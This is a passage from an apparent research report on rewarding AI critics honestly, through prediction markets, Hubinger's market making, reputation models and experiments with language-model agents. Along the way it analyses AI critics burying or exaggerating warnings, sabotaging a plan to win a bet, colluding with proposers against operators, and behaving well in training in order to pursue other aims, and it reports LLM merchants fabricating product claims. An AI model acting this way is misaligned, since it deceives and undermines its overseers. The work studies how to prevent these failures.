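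When results are slow to arrive, deposits limit how many warnings a critic can back. Each warning like the one about the migration ties up 25 for 90 days. A critic that starts with 100 and issues one such warning a week will have committed nearly all of it after four warnings, with the first result still more than two months away. Until then it can't back a fifth. Sun observes that limited resources force traders to choose which forecasts to correct. That is useful if it makes critics concentrate on serious faults, but less so if the most serious fault appears in week five.

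The operator could increase the budgets, although the penalty for a false alarm deters a critic with ample funds less. It could also pay interest on deposits. *Long Term Bets*, an essay on private betting, describes a service that holds both sides' money for years and pays the winner's chosen charity the original sum plus half of the investment returns. Interest compensates for the wait, but the critic still cannot use the money in the meantime.

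Another option is to let critics sell their contracts early, for example after the staff have discussed the warning for a week and the price has risen. They would then profit from a change in other people's opinions. Christiano (2018), in *Epistemic incentives and sluggish updating*, argues that comparing people's beliefs with their own later beliefs can be a more reliable test than comparing them with reality. But this test also gives people a reason to change their stated views slowly, to protect their credibility. A critic that sells after a week has a related incentive to say what others will soon accept, whether or not it is true.

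### Holding back information and causing the loss

Under a market scoring rule, a critic that trades once does best by reporting honestly. As Chen and Pennock explain, a critic that can trade again may do better by bluffing or gradually revealing its information, depending on what the critics know.

Suppose two critics each test a separate random sample of converted records, so their results are independent given whether the script is faulty. In a logarithmic market with a fixed order of trading, the only equilibrium is for each critic to trade honestly at its first opportunity. Now suppose one critic knows whether the script mishandles a certain type of record, and the other knows whether the database contains any such records. The two facts are unrelated, and data is lost only if both are true. Trading honestly right away is then no longer an equilibrium, and there is no equilibrium in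 which the price reflects everything the critics know after a finite number of trades. Chen and Pennock describe a partial remedy in which the operator lowers b over time, so that a critic earns less by waiting. A company could also allow each critic only one trade per plan.

A trader who can affect the event itself is harder to deal with. Chen and Pennock give the example of a developer who bets on when software will be finished and then works faster or slower to win the bet. The critic with 135 contracts on data loss is in a similar position. If it can edit the conversion script, it can make the loss happen. It would also profit from giving a warning too weak to make the team repair the script, because if the plan never ran as written, the operator would normally cancel the bet and return the deposit.

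Some payment rules ensure that no trader gains by harming the operator, but in the worst case their cost rises in proportion to the number of traders. Denying critics any access to the systems they bet on is cheaper. This is easy for a code reviewer, which only needs to read the plan. It is less reliable when another copy of the same model carries out the plan, since both copies might act to protect the bet.

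### Hubinger's market making

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, turns this weakness into a training method in *AI safety via market making* (2020). Traders bet on a person's final opinion and influence it by arguing. For a question such as "Is this migration plan safe to run?", the procedure has six steps.

1. A model called the market maker predicts the probability that a human will answer yes at the end of the procedure.
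2. A second model, the adversary, sees the prediction and writes an argument intended to move it as far as possible in either direction.
3. The market maker reads the argument and predicts again.
4. The two models repeat these steps until the prediction stops changing or they reach a set limit.
5. The human reads all the arguments and gives a final answer.
6. Training rewards the market maker for predictions close to that answer, and rewards the adversary at each step for the size of the change it caused.

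The developer then deploys the market maker to answer questions and discards the adversary.

The idea comes from an analogy with a trader who has a small budget and can take actions that change the probability of an event. The trader makes the most money by moving the probability as far as possible from the current price. If the price is stable with such a trader in the market, no available action would move the probability much. Similarly, a stable prediction from the market maker should mean that no further argument would change the human's mind. After enough training, the market maker could predict what the human would end up believing without anyone presenting the arguments.

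The adversary is a critic in this report's sense because its job is to find what the current answer has missed. Hubinger also lets it question and inspect earlier copies of itself. If an earlier argument contained a lie, the adversary earns a reward for exposing it, because doing so moves the prediction again. In the long run, the adversary should learn that lies do not change the final answer.

### Why the adversary must not look ahead

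Hubinger found that his proposal resembled an older one in Katja Grace's *How to buy a truth from a liar*. In it, a buyer wants the answer to a yes-or-no question from an expert who holds much of the evidence but may show only part of it. The buyer can check that each piece of evidence is real. Grace suggests paying the expert every time the buyer changes their mind within a set period. The expert should then leave the buyer with the correct answer, because otherwise the expert could earn another payment by changing the buyer's mind again.

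According to Hubinger, Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, considered this proposal and eventually judged it untenable because an expert that plans ahead would split its information into ever smaller pieces. The same would happen in market making. Suppose the adversary has ten pieces of evidence for each side, each strong enough to double the odds, and the market maker starts at 0.5 and takes each piece at face value. If the adversary presents all the evidence for one side and then all the evidence for the other, the prediction moves by about 0.5 each time, for a total reward of 1. If it alternates single pieces, the prediction moves between 0.5 and about 0.33 twenty times, for a total of about 3.3, although the human learns the same facts. Under Hanson's rule, neither sequence would earn anything, because the prediction ends where it began.

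Hubinger's solution is to require the adversary to be myopic at every step, so that it cares only about how far its next argument will move the prediction. It then has a reason to present everything that pushes in its chosen direction at once. He considers this requirement an advantage because he expects it to be considerably easier to check whether a system plans ahead at all than to check whether its planning stops at the end of an episode. Such checks are needed because an AI that cares about reward beyond the present episode might behave well in training so that developers deploy it, then pursue other aims.

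The best-known market proposal for AI safety fails if the adversary cares about its future reputation. It therefore excludes the lasting reputations that other proposals would give critics.

A myopic critic can still have a persistent record if it bets by a rule like Kelly's. A Kelly bettor maximises the expected logarithm of its wealth after the current bet. It never has to consider later bets, yet this policy gives the fastest long-run growth. A critic could follow such a rule one bet at a time while the operator carried its budget over from plan to plan, as long as the critic took prices as given and didn't plan how to influence them. It remains unclear whether training can produce a critic that reliably stays within those limits. Hubinger's plan for enforcing myopia, which uses a second model as an overseer, was untested when he proposed it.

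### Payment for persuasion

In Hubinger's scheme, rewards depend on what the human ends up believing, not on whether records go missing on day 90. The method therefore avoids the delay and can cover objections that no later event can settle. But a critic earns as much for a false argument as for a true one if both move the prediction equally far. Hubinger accepts that some false arguments may remain more convincing than any true argument, even after the human has heard every reply.

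Rohin Shah, also an AI safety researcher, raised further objections in the comments on the proposal. In one, he compared market making with debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. The judge only has to decide which argument is better, whereas the human in market making has to reach the right conclusion from the arguments alone. Suppose the question is the sum of a long list of numbers, and the human can add only two at a time. Debaters can repeatedly split the list in half and argue only about the half where they disagree, so the number of steps grows with the logarithm of the list's length, but in market making the human would have to check the whole sum.

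Hubinger replied that an argument could cite the market maker's answers for the two halves, which would make the process very short. Shah answered that the human would then be trusting claims nobody had checked. The market maker might justify "8 − 5 = 2" by citing its answer that 2 + 5 is 8, then justify that answer by citing the subtraction. Hubinger's method needs questions that break down into clearly simpler ones, but it is hard to say what the simpler version of "Is this plan safe?" would be.

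Shah also doubted that training would settle on the truth, because the adversary would earn nothing if the market maker gave the correct answer immediately. Suppose the human must estimate how many of a very large number of coins landed heads, and assumes that half of the unseen coins did. The adversary can reveal coins at random, which keeps the human's final estimate unpredictable and moves it by half a coin each time. Hubinger objected that an adversary that considers how its habits affect the market maker's training is not myopic in the sense he requires. Shah asked what training process would produce an adversary that is, and Hubinger agreed that ordinary training would not guarantee it. Another commenter pointed out that the adversary might do best with a first argument that persuades the human to stop reading.

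### Tests with language models

Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tested a simplified version of market making. One language model played both the market maker and the trader, and the market maker's final judgement replaced the human's. The market maker gave an answer, its reasons and a probability, and the trader argued for a change. They stopped after ten judgements, or earlier if the last three probabilities were within 0.2 of one another. The researchers compared the accuracy of the first and final answers on five sets of questions about facts, common sense and ethics.

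The change in accuracy varied widely between models. The Qwen3 models gained 6 to 10 percentage points on average, depending on the question set, and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 gained 11 to 18 points on every set. The GPT models gained 2.7 points on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, but lost a point on questions about justice. The larger of OpenAI's two open-weight models gained half a point on TruthfulQA and became less accurate on the other four sets. Llama 70B gained 17 points on TruthfulQA and 4 on everyday ethical dilemmas, but got slightly worse on justice and on basic moral intuitions.

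These gains show that arguing with a copy of itself can help a model correct its first answer. They are weak evidence about incentives, because the trader had no money, budget or memory of earlier questions, and the researchers assumed it argued in good faith. Some of the improvement may come just from extra rounds of reasoning, although Gho and colleagues report that market making reached up to 8% higher accuracy than debate.

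*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tested a market in which budgets carried over. Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B bet on which of two answers to each TruthfulQA question was correct, using a logarithmic market with the liquidity parameter b set to 100. Each copy began with $100 and kept its winnings and losses over 50 questions. A copy bet only if its stated confidence was above the current price, and it staked a share of its wealth equal to the difference, up to 95%.

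The market's answer was correct 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single copy working alone. The copies tended to make the same mistakes, with an average correlation of 0.70 between their errors. Begin and colleagues estimate that N agents whose errors have correlation ρ are equivalent to N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent forecasters, which is about 1.4 for ten copies. Adding more copies hardly helps, since the figure can never exceed 1/ρ, and markets of 5 to 40 copies were all about equally accurate.

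Much of the correlation came from preference optimisation, training that makes models favour the answers people prefer. Comparing Tulu 3 models from before and after this stage shows that it raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 at 8 billion parameters and from 0.47 to 0.75 at 70 billion. TruthfulQA may exaggerate the problem because it targets misconceptions that models pick up from similar training text.

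For a company with several critics, whether they disagree matters more than the choice of payment rule, because wealth can move towards the better critic only when they do. Ten copies that miss the same fault will all keep their budgets. Using models from different families helped, with a correlation of 0.40 between them. Giving copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered their correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy. But at a correlation of 0.40 or 0.44, ten agents are equivalent to only a little over two independent forecasters.

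Begin and colleagues also told some agents to bet against the truth. With nine honest agents and one adversary, debate was more accurate than the market (74.0% against 67.6%). With one honest agent and nine adversaries, the market was more accurate (59.6% against 44.0%). Accuracy in that market rose to 75.2% when the researchers' software kept adversaries from betting if the price of the correct answer was already above 0.65. The paper describes this as adversaries deterring themselves, but the models did not choose to abstain. The result is therefore evidence of what would happen if high prices deterred adversaries, but not that they would.

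The prompts for honest traders contained the question, the possible answers and the current prices, but not the agent's wealth or past results. The persistent budgets therefore could not give any copy a reason to answer more carefully, though they could change how much each copy's opinion counted. Begin and colleagues do not report a market in which budgets reset after each question, so it is unclear whether carrying them over improved accuracy. They warn that carrying budgets over may have made early luck more important, because a copy that won its first few bets could place larger ones afterwards.

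## What changes when a track record buys future influence

Suppose a critic considers its future standing when deciding what to report. Economists have long studied employees and advisers in this position. A valuable reputation keeps an adviser honest in some of their models but gives a well-meaning adviser a reason to mislead in others.

### When honesty pays

Suppose the critic can gain g by burying an objection, perhaps because the team favours reviewers that let its work through. With probability q, the operator finds out and takes away the critic's standing, which was worth v on every later task. The critic gives the next task a weight of d compared with the present one, the task after that a weight of d², and so on, where d is less than 1. It therefore expects to lose q·v·(d + d² + d³ + …), and honesty pays when

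q·d·v/(1 − d) ≥ g.

With g = 1, q = 0.5 and v = 0.2, d must be at least 10/11, or about 0.91.

The weight d reflects both the critic's patience and the chance that there will be a next task. If there is a one-in-eight chance that the operator will replace the critic after each task, d cannot exceed 0.875, and even a perfectly patient critic does better by burying the objection. Companies replace AI models often, so a d high enough to prevent this is hard to achieve. Better detection lowers the required d, to about 0.83 if the operator always finds out.

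Delay makes it harder. If a critic reviews one migration a week and waits 90 days for each result, any loss of standing comes about 13 tasks later instead of on the next one. The expected loss then falls to q·d¹³·v/(1 − d), and d has to be about 0.95.

A known retirement date also weakens a critic's incentive to be honest. Even a critic that values all its tasks equally needs at least ten more tasks ahead of it for honesty to be worthwhile, because each puts only 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 at risk. Tadelis (2001), in *The Market For Reputations As An Incentive Mechanism*, starts from the same problem in human careers, where the incentive to work hard disappears as retirement approaches. He studies what happens when owners can trade their firms' reputations. An owner who is about to leave then has a reason to protect the firm's name, because a buyer will pay for it.

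An operator could let a new critic inherit the old one's record, but the record would then describe a different model. A similar problem arises when people buy and sell business names that carry reputations. Wolitzky's MIT lecture *Reputation in Markets* (2024) describes a model by George Mailath and Larry Samuelson in which competent newcomers buy names with middling reputations and build them up, while some inept ones buy names with excellent reputations and deplete them.

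### Why effort fades

The honesty condition does not account for the operator also trying to learn how good the critic is. This can motivate the critic to work hard even when nobody suspects it of cheating. In Bengt Holmström's model of career concerns, as set out in Wolitzky's lecture, a worker's output in each period is the sum of ability, effort and luck. Nobody knows the worker's ability, including the worker. Employers observe the output, update their estimate of ability, and pay the worker what they expect the next period's output to be.

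Extra effort raises output, which makes the worker look more able. In equilibrium, employers allow for this and aren't misled. But the worker can't cut back, because employers would mistake the drop in output for a lack of ability.

The incentive fades as evidence builds up. If the operator's initial opinion of a critic carries as much weight as one review, an extra point of performance on the first review raises the operator's estimate by half a point. On the 99th review, it raises the estimate by a hundredth of a point. Under this model, a critic would therefore read plans thoroughly while it is new and carelessly once established. *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrects some errors in Holmström's mathematics and finds that the results stay qualitatively the same.

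The prediction depends on the critic having a reason to limit its effort. A language model doesn't get tired, so the prediction may not apply unless the operator charges the critic for computing time or training has favoured short answers.

The incentive lasts if the critic's ability keeps changing, because there is always something new to learn about it. Suppose random changes in ability between tasks have 1% of the variance of luck, and d is 0.95. In Holmström's model, the critic's incentive then settles at about 64% of the level that would produce the efficient amount of effort. A model with fixed weights doesn't change in this way, but an operator who updates the model behind a critic's name makes the critic's ability uncertain again.

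Mailath and Samuelson's model gives a sharper version of the same result. A firm is either competent or inept, and only a competent firm can choose to work hard. If firms never change type, no equilibrium in pure strategies includes hard work, because a firm with a nearly perfect reputation could safely slack off, and customers know it. If a firm's type sometimes changes at random, a bad result always gives customers new reason to doubt the firm, and hard work becomes possible as long as it is not too burdensome. Some turnover therefore helps keep critics working, but replacing them too often leaves them with no future influence to protect.

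Critics' effort may also depend on which events the operator records. Simon Board and Moritz Meyer-ter-Vehn model a firm whose quality depends on its past investment, much as a critic's quality might depend on how well it has maintained its notes and tests. If customers learn only from breakthroughs that prove high quality, firms with poor reputations invest, while firms with good ones stop investing until their reputations decay. If customers learn only from breakdowns that prove low quality, well-regarded firms keep investing to avoid one, but a firm that suffers a breakdown stops investing permanently. An operator that logs only confirmed warnings should therefore expect critics with good reputations to reduce their effort, and one that logs only missed faults should expect critics to stop trying after a bad miss.

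### Agreeing with the others

Critics that want to look capable may also hide what they know. David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein studied this in financial markets, where advisers want clients to think they are smart. If everyone already thinks one of two investments is much better, an adviser who honestly recommends the other will look less smart, so advisers don't always report honestly.

Suppose other critics have approved a plan and everyone now gives it a 90% chance of being sound. A new critic is equally likely to be sharp or dull, and doesn't know which it is. A sharp critic judges the plan correctly 90% of the time, and a dull one half the time. If the operator takes the new critic's report as honest, calling the plan sound raises the operator's estimate that the critic is sharp from 50% to 62%, while calling it faulty lowers that estimate to 26%. The critic therefore does best to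 echo the others, and an operator who understands this will learn nothing from its approval.

The economists Marco Ottaviani and Peter Sørensen found that advisers who want to look well informed usually don't report everything they know, even when clients compare their advice with what later happens. In the example, the operator's estimate of the chance that the critic is sharp rises to 64% if its report proves right and falls to 17% if it proves wrong. After finding signs of a fault, the critic puts the chance of a real fault at about 21%, since its reading may be mistaken and the plan looked sound beforehand. It therefore expects the operator's estimate to be 26% if it objects and 54% if it says nothing.

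The team from the earlier migration example would repair the script at any risk above 20%, so it would have wanted this warning. In this example, the critic hides every sign of a fault when the initial risk is below 30%, even though warning about unlikely faults is a large part of a critic's job.

Asking the critic for a probability instead of a verdict lets it report 21% without pretending to be sure, provided that the operator rewards it in proportion to its proper scores. Adding these scores across tasks doesn't change the best report. The critic again has a reason to pretend if the operator judges talent from the forecasts and gives more work to critics that sound well informed. Hiding earlier reviews from later critics also prevents direct copying, but a critic can still guess the popular answer.

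### Avoiding a suspect message

A critic may stay silent because telling the truth would make it look biased. Stephen Morris modelled an adviser who is either well-meaning or always wants the same decision, and who will later advise the same client on a more important decision. As Wolitzky describes the result, when the later decision matters enough, the first advice contains no information. Well-meaning advisers avoid the message that a biased one would prefer, and biased advisers then avoid it too.

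Suppose 20% of critics are biased against a particular supplier and object to every plan that uses its software. The other critics object to one such plan in ten. After an objection, the chance that the critic is biased rises from 20% to 71%. If the fault later proves real, that chance falls back to about 20%. But a critic that missed or ignored the fault would be under no suspicion, because biased critics always object. A fair critic that cares enough about its influence over later decisions will therefore let the faulty plan pass. An AI company that uses its own model to review a competitor's work could face this problem.

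In *Bad Reputation*, Ely and Välimäki (2003) take the idea further with a model in which an expert's wish to look good destroys all the value of the expert's service. In Wolitzky's account of the model, the expert is a car mechanic. Each car is equally likely to need a tune-up or a new engine, and only the mechanic can tell which. A good mechanic wants what the customer wants, but a bad one always replaces the engine. Customers can see which repairs the mechanic has done, but not whether the cars needed them.

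If a mechanic replaces enough engines in a row, customers stop coming. When one more replacement would drive them away, a good mechanic has a reason to do a tune-up even on a car that needs a new engine, because a bad mechanic would never do a tune-up. The next customer expects this and stays away. Customers therefore leave one replacement earlier, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier replacement until nobody hires the mechanic at all.

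Suppose the right repair is worth 1, and the wrong one −2, to both the customer and the good mechanic. At the critical point, the right repair yields 1 now and nothing afterwards. A needless tune-up loses 2 now but yields 1 from every later customer, which is better when d is at least 0.75. A critic patient enough to meet the honesty condition at 0.91 would be well above that threshold. In this model, patience makes the problem worse. As d approaches 1, a good mechanic's payoff falls to zero, even if customers start out almost certain that the mechanic is good.

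An AI critic that recommends rebuilding a plan from scratch is like a mechanic who recommends a new engine. If it has just recommended several rebuilds, it might suggest a patch for the next plan, regardless of what it found, to show that it isn't an alarmist.

According to Ely, Fudenberg and Levine's *When is Reputation Bad?* (2002), the result requires that customers be free to stay away, and that every action that would make them want to hire the expert have some chance of being taken as a sign of a bad expert. A company can remove the first condition by making review compulsory. It can also record whether each rebuild was necessary, which the mechanic's customers never learn. Ely and Välimäki show that the loss can be avoided when all parties have long-run objectives, as a company that uses the same critic for years would.

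Adding critics with no career to protect also helps if there are enough of them. With these payoffs, customers always hire if more than a third of mechanics do the right repair regardless of reputation. A few aren't enough, because customers still have to worry about what an ordinary good mechanic will do at the critical point.

The team under review shouldn't choose its own critic. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?*, a study of vehicle emission inspections in California, finds that customers were 30% more likely to return to a firm that had passed their vehicle than to one that had failed it. A firm can therefore earn repeat business by being lenient. An AI critic whose work depends on the goodwill of the teams it reviews has the same incentive.

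### The credibility trilemma

So far, the critic has gained influence from its record. Some systems grant influence according to how confident an agent says it is. Lovén and colleagues analysed this arrangement in May 2026. In their model, an agent chooses an action that has a probability p of success, which only the agent knows, and reports a confidence r. The system approves the action with probability A(r), and approval is worth B to the agent. The agent also pays a Brier penalty for inaccuracy, so its expected payoff, leaving out a term it cannot affect, is

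−(r − p)² + B·A(r).

The penalty alone would make r = p the best report, but it is almost flat near that point. An exaggeration of 0.01 adds 0.0001 to the penalty, and one of 0.1 adds 0.01. If a slightly higher report makes approval slightly more likely, the gain from a small enough exaggeration outweighs the added penalty. When A is smooth and B is small, the best report is roughly p + (B/2)·A′(p), where A′(p) is the rate at which approval rises with confidence. The score stays strictly proper only if the bonus is the same for every report.

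With a fixed threshold t, an agent whose true confidence p is below t exaggerates when B is greater than (t − p)². If t is 0.8 and B is 0.01, every agent whose true confidence is between 0.7 and 0.8 reports 0.8.

Lovén and colleagues call the result a trilemma. If some of the most useful actions fall below the threshold, an agent can consistently do any two of these things but not all three: choose the most useful action, report its confidence honestly, and act without asking permission. An agent that gives up autonomy asks permission when it is unsure. One that gives up honesty overstates its confidence, and one that gives up usefulness picks an easier action it is sure about.

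The operator can compensate for the exaggeration by raising the threshold. In the example, if the threshold is 0.9, only agents with a true confidence of at least 0.8 find it worthwhile to claim 0.9. The system then approves the right actions, although the reports are false. The operator must know B to choose the threshold, and the method fails when B is above 0.04, because agents with a true confidence below 0.8 will then exaggerate all the way to 1.

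The same argument applies to a critic that gains standing whenever a team heeds its warnings. Suppose the team acts on any risk above 20% and the critic believes the risk is 15%. Overstating the risk enough to reach the threshold worsens the critic's expected score by only 0.0025, so even a small bonus for being heeded will lead it to exaggerate.

A track record can cause similar trouble if influence depends on a cutoff. Suppose a critic will lose its place unless it gains at least 0.5 on the migration forecast. With a baseline of 0.1, an honest report of 30% can gain at most 0.32. A report of 60% gains 0.65 if data is lost, so the critic must exaggerate to have any chance of keeping its place. Lovén and colleagues point to forecasting competitions, where a prize for the winner alone encourages extreme forecasts for much the same reason. Influence that rises steadily with the total score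 doesn't create this incentive.

### How far the trilemma applies

The theorem concerns honesty on each task, which is stricter than the usual test of calibration. An agent might have a 90% chance of success on half its tasks and a 70% chance on the rest. If it always reports 80%, its reports match its overall success rate and always meet a threshold of 0.8. It would pass an ordinary calibration audit, but its reports would be useless for deciding which tasks to approve.

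The agent in the model knows its chance of success and picks the report that earns the most reward, but language models may do neither. Lovén and colleagues argue that training can do the optimising instead, and they prove that, for certain kinds of randomness in the reports, training pushes an honest agent towards exaggeration. With a sharp threshold, however, a learner that makes only small changes can remain honest, because a slight exaggeration carries a penalty and brings no benefit until it reaches the threshold.

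They also tested the effect by selecting among a model's answers. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small language model, produced up to 32 answers to each of 100 questions, and software chose the answer with the best combination of Brier score and bonus for clearing the threshold. The confidence figure came from the probabilities the model gave to its own words. Brier losses were 41% higher with the largest bonus than with none. On questions where the model's true accuracy was below a threshold of 0.7, about 66% of the selected reports fell just above the threshold, compared with 19% when there was only one answer to choose from. Two other small models showed the same pattern.

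This is good evidence that such a bonus rewards exaggeration. It is weaker evidence about whether a model would learn to exaggerate, because the software made every choice and already knew which answers were correct.

The model also covers only a single decision, so an agent caught exaggerating has nothing further to lose. A career of many decisions could in principle deter exaggeration, but exaggeration is hard to detect. By the bound Lovén and colleagues use, about 600 resolved reports are enough to detect an exaggeration of 0.1 with a 5% chance of error in either direction. With fewer reports, q in the honesty condition may be very small.

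One proposed remedy is to divide the roles. A separate critic estimates the chance of success, and training rewards it only for accuracy, not for getting the action approved. This critic has no incentive to exaggerate, but it needs as much knowledge as the agent that acts. Errors in its estimates will let some unsuitable actions through, roughly in proportion to the size of the errors. The other remedy commits the agent in advance to passing uncertain tasks to a competent person or system. That keeps the benefit of those tasks, but something must enforce the commitment.

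Dividing the roles solves the problem by removing the critic's stake in the decision. The critic can still have a career if the operator keeps its score separate from the immediate reward. For example, the operator could give every warning equal consideration this quarter, whatever number the critic states, and assign next quarter's work in proportion to resolved scores. The critic would then benefit from being accurate, but not from winning the current argument.

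### Starting again under a new name

All of this assumes that a bad record follows the critic. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick studied online communities, where people can easily drop one name and return under another. If a community trusts newcomers, anyone can cheat and come back under a new name. The community therefore has to treat all newcomers badly for a while, even the honest ones, so that cheaters are worse off when they abandon an old name. Friedman and Resnick described this as making newcomers pay their dues.

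The honesty condition determines how long a new critic must go without standing. With g = 1, q = 0.5, v = 0.2 and d = 0.95, suppose that a disgraced critic can return at once but has no standing for its first k tasks. Its expected loss is q·v·d·(1 − dᵏ)/(1 − d), which is at least 1 only if k is 15 or more. Every new critic must then complete 15 tasks without influence, and the company ignores good warnings in the meantime.

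Friedman and Resnick considered charging for new names, and also issuing each person a single identifier that couldn't be replaced or traced back to them. On an open market for critics, identifying the model isn't enough, because thousands of businesses may offer critics built on the same model. The identifier would have to belong to whoever deploys the critic and can be held responsible for its failures.

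### Bargains between proposer and critic

Repeated play can also help a critic and a proposer collude against the operator. Suppose the proposer leaves an easy fault in each plan for the critic to find, and the critic doesn't report the serious ones. The critic builds a good record, and the proposer gets its plans approved. If colluding is worth b per task to the critic and exposing the arrangement would earn it a one-time reward h, the critic stays quiet when d·b/(1 − d) is at least h. With b = 0.2 and h = 1, this holds when d is above about 0.83, so a critic with the 0.91 needed for honesty is also patient enough to collude.

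At d = 10/11, the operator can make exposure worthwhile by raising the reward above 2. It can also leave the reward at 1 and run a check after each task, if each check has more than about an 8% chance of uncovering the bargain and ending it.

According to Drexler's *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), collusion is easier among a few similar AI systems that communicate freely, have information about their situation, and make repeated decisions that the others can see. It is harder among many different systems with limited communication, especially if one defector can spoil the plan. The episodic runs that Drexler favours also make collusion harder, because each decision is effectively a one-off. A critic with a persistent track record loses that protection, and a shared memory may also give it a way to communicate.

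Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, disputed an earlier version of Drexler's argument in an online discussion. He thought it hubristic to expect systems much smarter than people to betray one another when all of them would do better by cooperating. Such systems could predict how the others would reason and cooperate with those likely to cooperate in return, even without a shared past. If he is right, erasing a critic's memory will not prevent collusion among sufficiently capable systems.

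Drexler replied that ruling out a whole family of designs would take something close to a theorem. He claimed only that some arrangements resist collusion, so finding one that fails does not refute him. Yudkowsky accepted that a formal proof was unlikely and that developers might keep relatively weak systems from cooperating. But he doubted that weak systems could do enough to protect the world from stronger ones built soon afterwards. Drexler answered that the weaker systems could still be excellent at bounded work such as engineering design, planning and adversarial testing, and that people could use them to build defences in advance.

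Copies of the same model are difficult for Drexler's approach because they may reason alike and support one another's answers without having agreed to do so. He suggested treating several copies as a single source of information, restricting what they can tell one another, and re-running them from saved states to see whether their answers stay consistent. These precautions matter for a proposer and critic built on the same model even when neither has a memory.

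When critics have lasting track records, the operator can keep the records but rotate the critics. If it assigns one of ten critics at random to each plan, a particular proposer and critic will work together only a tenth as often. At d = 10/11, the future value of their bargain to the critic falls from 2 to 0.2, well below the reward of 1 for exposing it. The critic's record still follows it from plan to plan, so its reason to be honest with the operator is unchanged. Rotation fails if all ten critics would honour the same bargain, which is most likely when they run on the same model or read the same memory.

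## Experiments that give language-model agents a reputation to lose

In several recent experiments, a score, rating or history follows a language-model agent from one round to the next. Most of them test sellers, expert advisers or players of simple games, so they apply to critics only by analogy. Some agents are shown their own rating as it falls, while others are told only that future partners will see what they did. In every experiment, the model receives the record as text in its prompt, and the model's weights don't change.

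Simulated peer review comes closest to a critic's work. *Modeling LLM Agent Reviewer Dynamics in Elo-Ranked Review System* (2026) describes a setup in which three language-model reviewers with different personas assess each paper, read one another's reviews and may then revise their own. An area chair makes the final decision and can consult each reviewer's Elo rating, a running score like those used in chess. After each round, each reviewer receives its rating change, and a short summary goes at the top of its next prompt so that it can adjust its strategy to raise the rating. The chair can use the ratings to discount weak reviewers even if no reviewer improves, but a reviewer's attempts to raise its rating will lead to better reviews only if better reviews earn higher ratings.

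*MiniRep* (2026) uses records only in the first of these ways. Several agents debate a question, and the method weights each agent's answer by its quality on the current task and the agent's past performance. The method had the highest average accuracy on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, both with and without an attacker in the group. It did worse than the best alternatives on a coding test and on classifying emotions in text.

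### A falling rating for merchants that invent product features

In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent changes its conduct when its reputation suffers. They built a simulated marketplace from the catalogues of 3,350 real brands, in which language models write the product listings. Each merchant sees its rivals' current listings and some of its own product's true features, then decides what to advertise. They measured fabrication as the share of added claims that the full product record does not support.

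Explicitly telling merchants to list only genuine features had little effect. Under competitive pressure, they still fabricated 63–80% of the claims they added. But the researchers pressed the models hard. In one prompt, they told the merchant that omitting any feature a top rival lists would lose the sale, and that it should ignore generic disclaimers.

The platform in the simulation cannot check claims. It sees only complaints, which come from some of the misled customers and, by mistake, from a few satisfied ones. After each round it reduces the merchant's reputation r, a number between 0 and 1 that the merchant sees as a star rating, by

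c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ).

D is the complaint rate, τ is the rate the platform allows without penalty, and c sets the overall severity. The factor with λ makes the penalty harsher for merchants with good reputations, because buyers check a trusted merchant's claims less and so complain less often when they are misled. With λ set to 3.6, the value Yang and colleagues chose, the penalty for the same excess of complaints is 4.6 times as large for a top-rated merchant as for one with no reputation. Reputation recovers a little each round, and merchants with low ratings reach fewer buyers.

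The forgiven rate, about 7.5%, protects honest merchants from mistaken complaints. Honest merchants kept all their sales under this rule and 91% under a constant penalty that forgave nothing.

To find out what changes a merchant's behaviour, the researchers ran 30 competing merchants for six rounds in each of four arms and repeated this in 30 versions of the market. They told every merchant that it should maximise long-run sales and that its sales depended on its star rating, but they didn't tell any merchant that false claims would lower the rating.

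| Arm | Does lying lower the merchant's reputation? | Note added to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| A | No | None |
| B | No | Neutral note |
| C | Yes | Neutral note |
| D | Yes | Warning after a fall in reputation |

The warning in arm D said that the merchant's reputation and sales had fallen because of its last listing change, and asked it to reverse that change. The neutral note, which was about as long, asked the merchant to review the organisation and wording of its listing. Merchants in arms B and C received the note in the same rounds as the matching merchant in arm D received the warning. This controls for the effect of stopping to reflect.

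The neutral note changed fabrication by no more than four percentage points on any model. Adding the penalty made almost no further difference. Merchants in arm C could see their ratings and sales falling, but they kept fabricating about as much as merchants that lost nothing by fabricating.

Only arm D changed much. In the version with memory, the warning stayed in the prompt for the rest of the run after a merchant's reputation first fell. Compared with arm B, this version reduced fabrication by 57 percentage points on Gemma 3 27B and 62 on Llama 3.3 70B, the two models that fabricated most, and by 17 points on GPT-4.1 mini and 34 on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without memory, the warning appeared only in the round after a fall. Merchants then became honest for a while, recovered their ratings and started fabricating again.

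The researchers also tried telling merchants in every round that unsupported claims lead to complaints, a lower reputation and fewer buyers, without warning them after their reputation fell. These merchants' fabrication rate stayed near 50%, compared with 6–31% for merchants that received the warning.

### The penalty or the note

Yang and colleagues conclude that the merchants became honest out of self-interest. The models fabricated claims when there was no penalty and held back when fabricating reduced their sales, although the warning never mentioned honesty or false claims. The researchers also used another model to classify the reasons merchants gave for their choices. When merchants faced both the penalty and the warning, 62–80% of these explanations blamed a claim the merchant had added for a fall in its own rating or sales, and no more than 13% cited a rule about honesty.

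A simpler explanation is that the merchants followed the instructions in the note. They read that their last change was hurting them and that they should reverse it. In the memory version, they also read that they must not reintroduce the change, even though their score had recovered. A model that follows instructions but has no interest in its sales would behave the same way. Its stated reasons would look the same too, because a merchant that only paraphrased the warning would count as having corrected itself.

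None of the four arms gave the warning to merchants whose reputation had not fallen, a test that would have helped separate the two explanations. But Yang and colleagues mention that a version of the warning shown in every round made merchants honest even where lying carried no penalty, as did a version that spelled out the honesty rule. They take this as a reason to show the warning only after a real fall. The result also suggests that the right words can produce honesty without a penalty. Since the penalty without the warning changed almost nothing, the experiment is better evidence that well-timed instructions produce honesty than that self-interest does.

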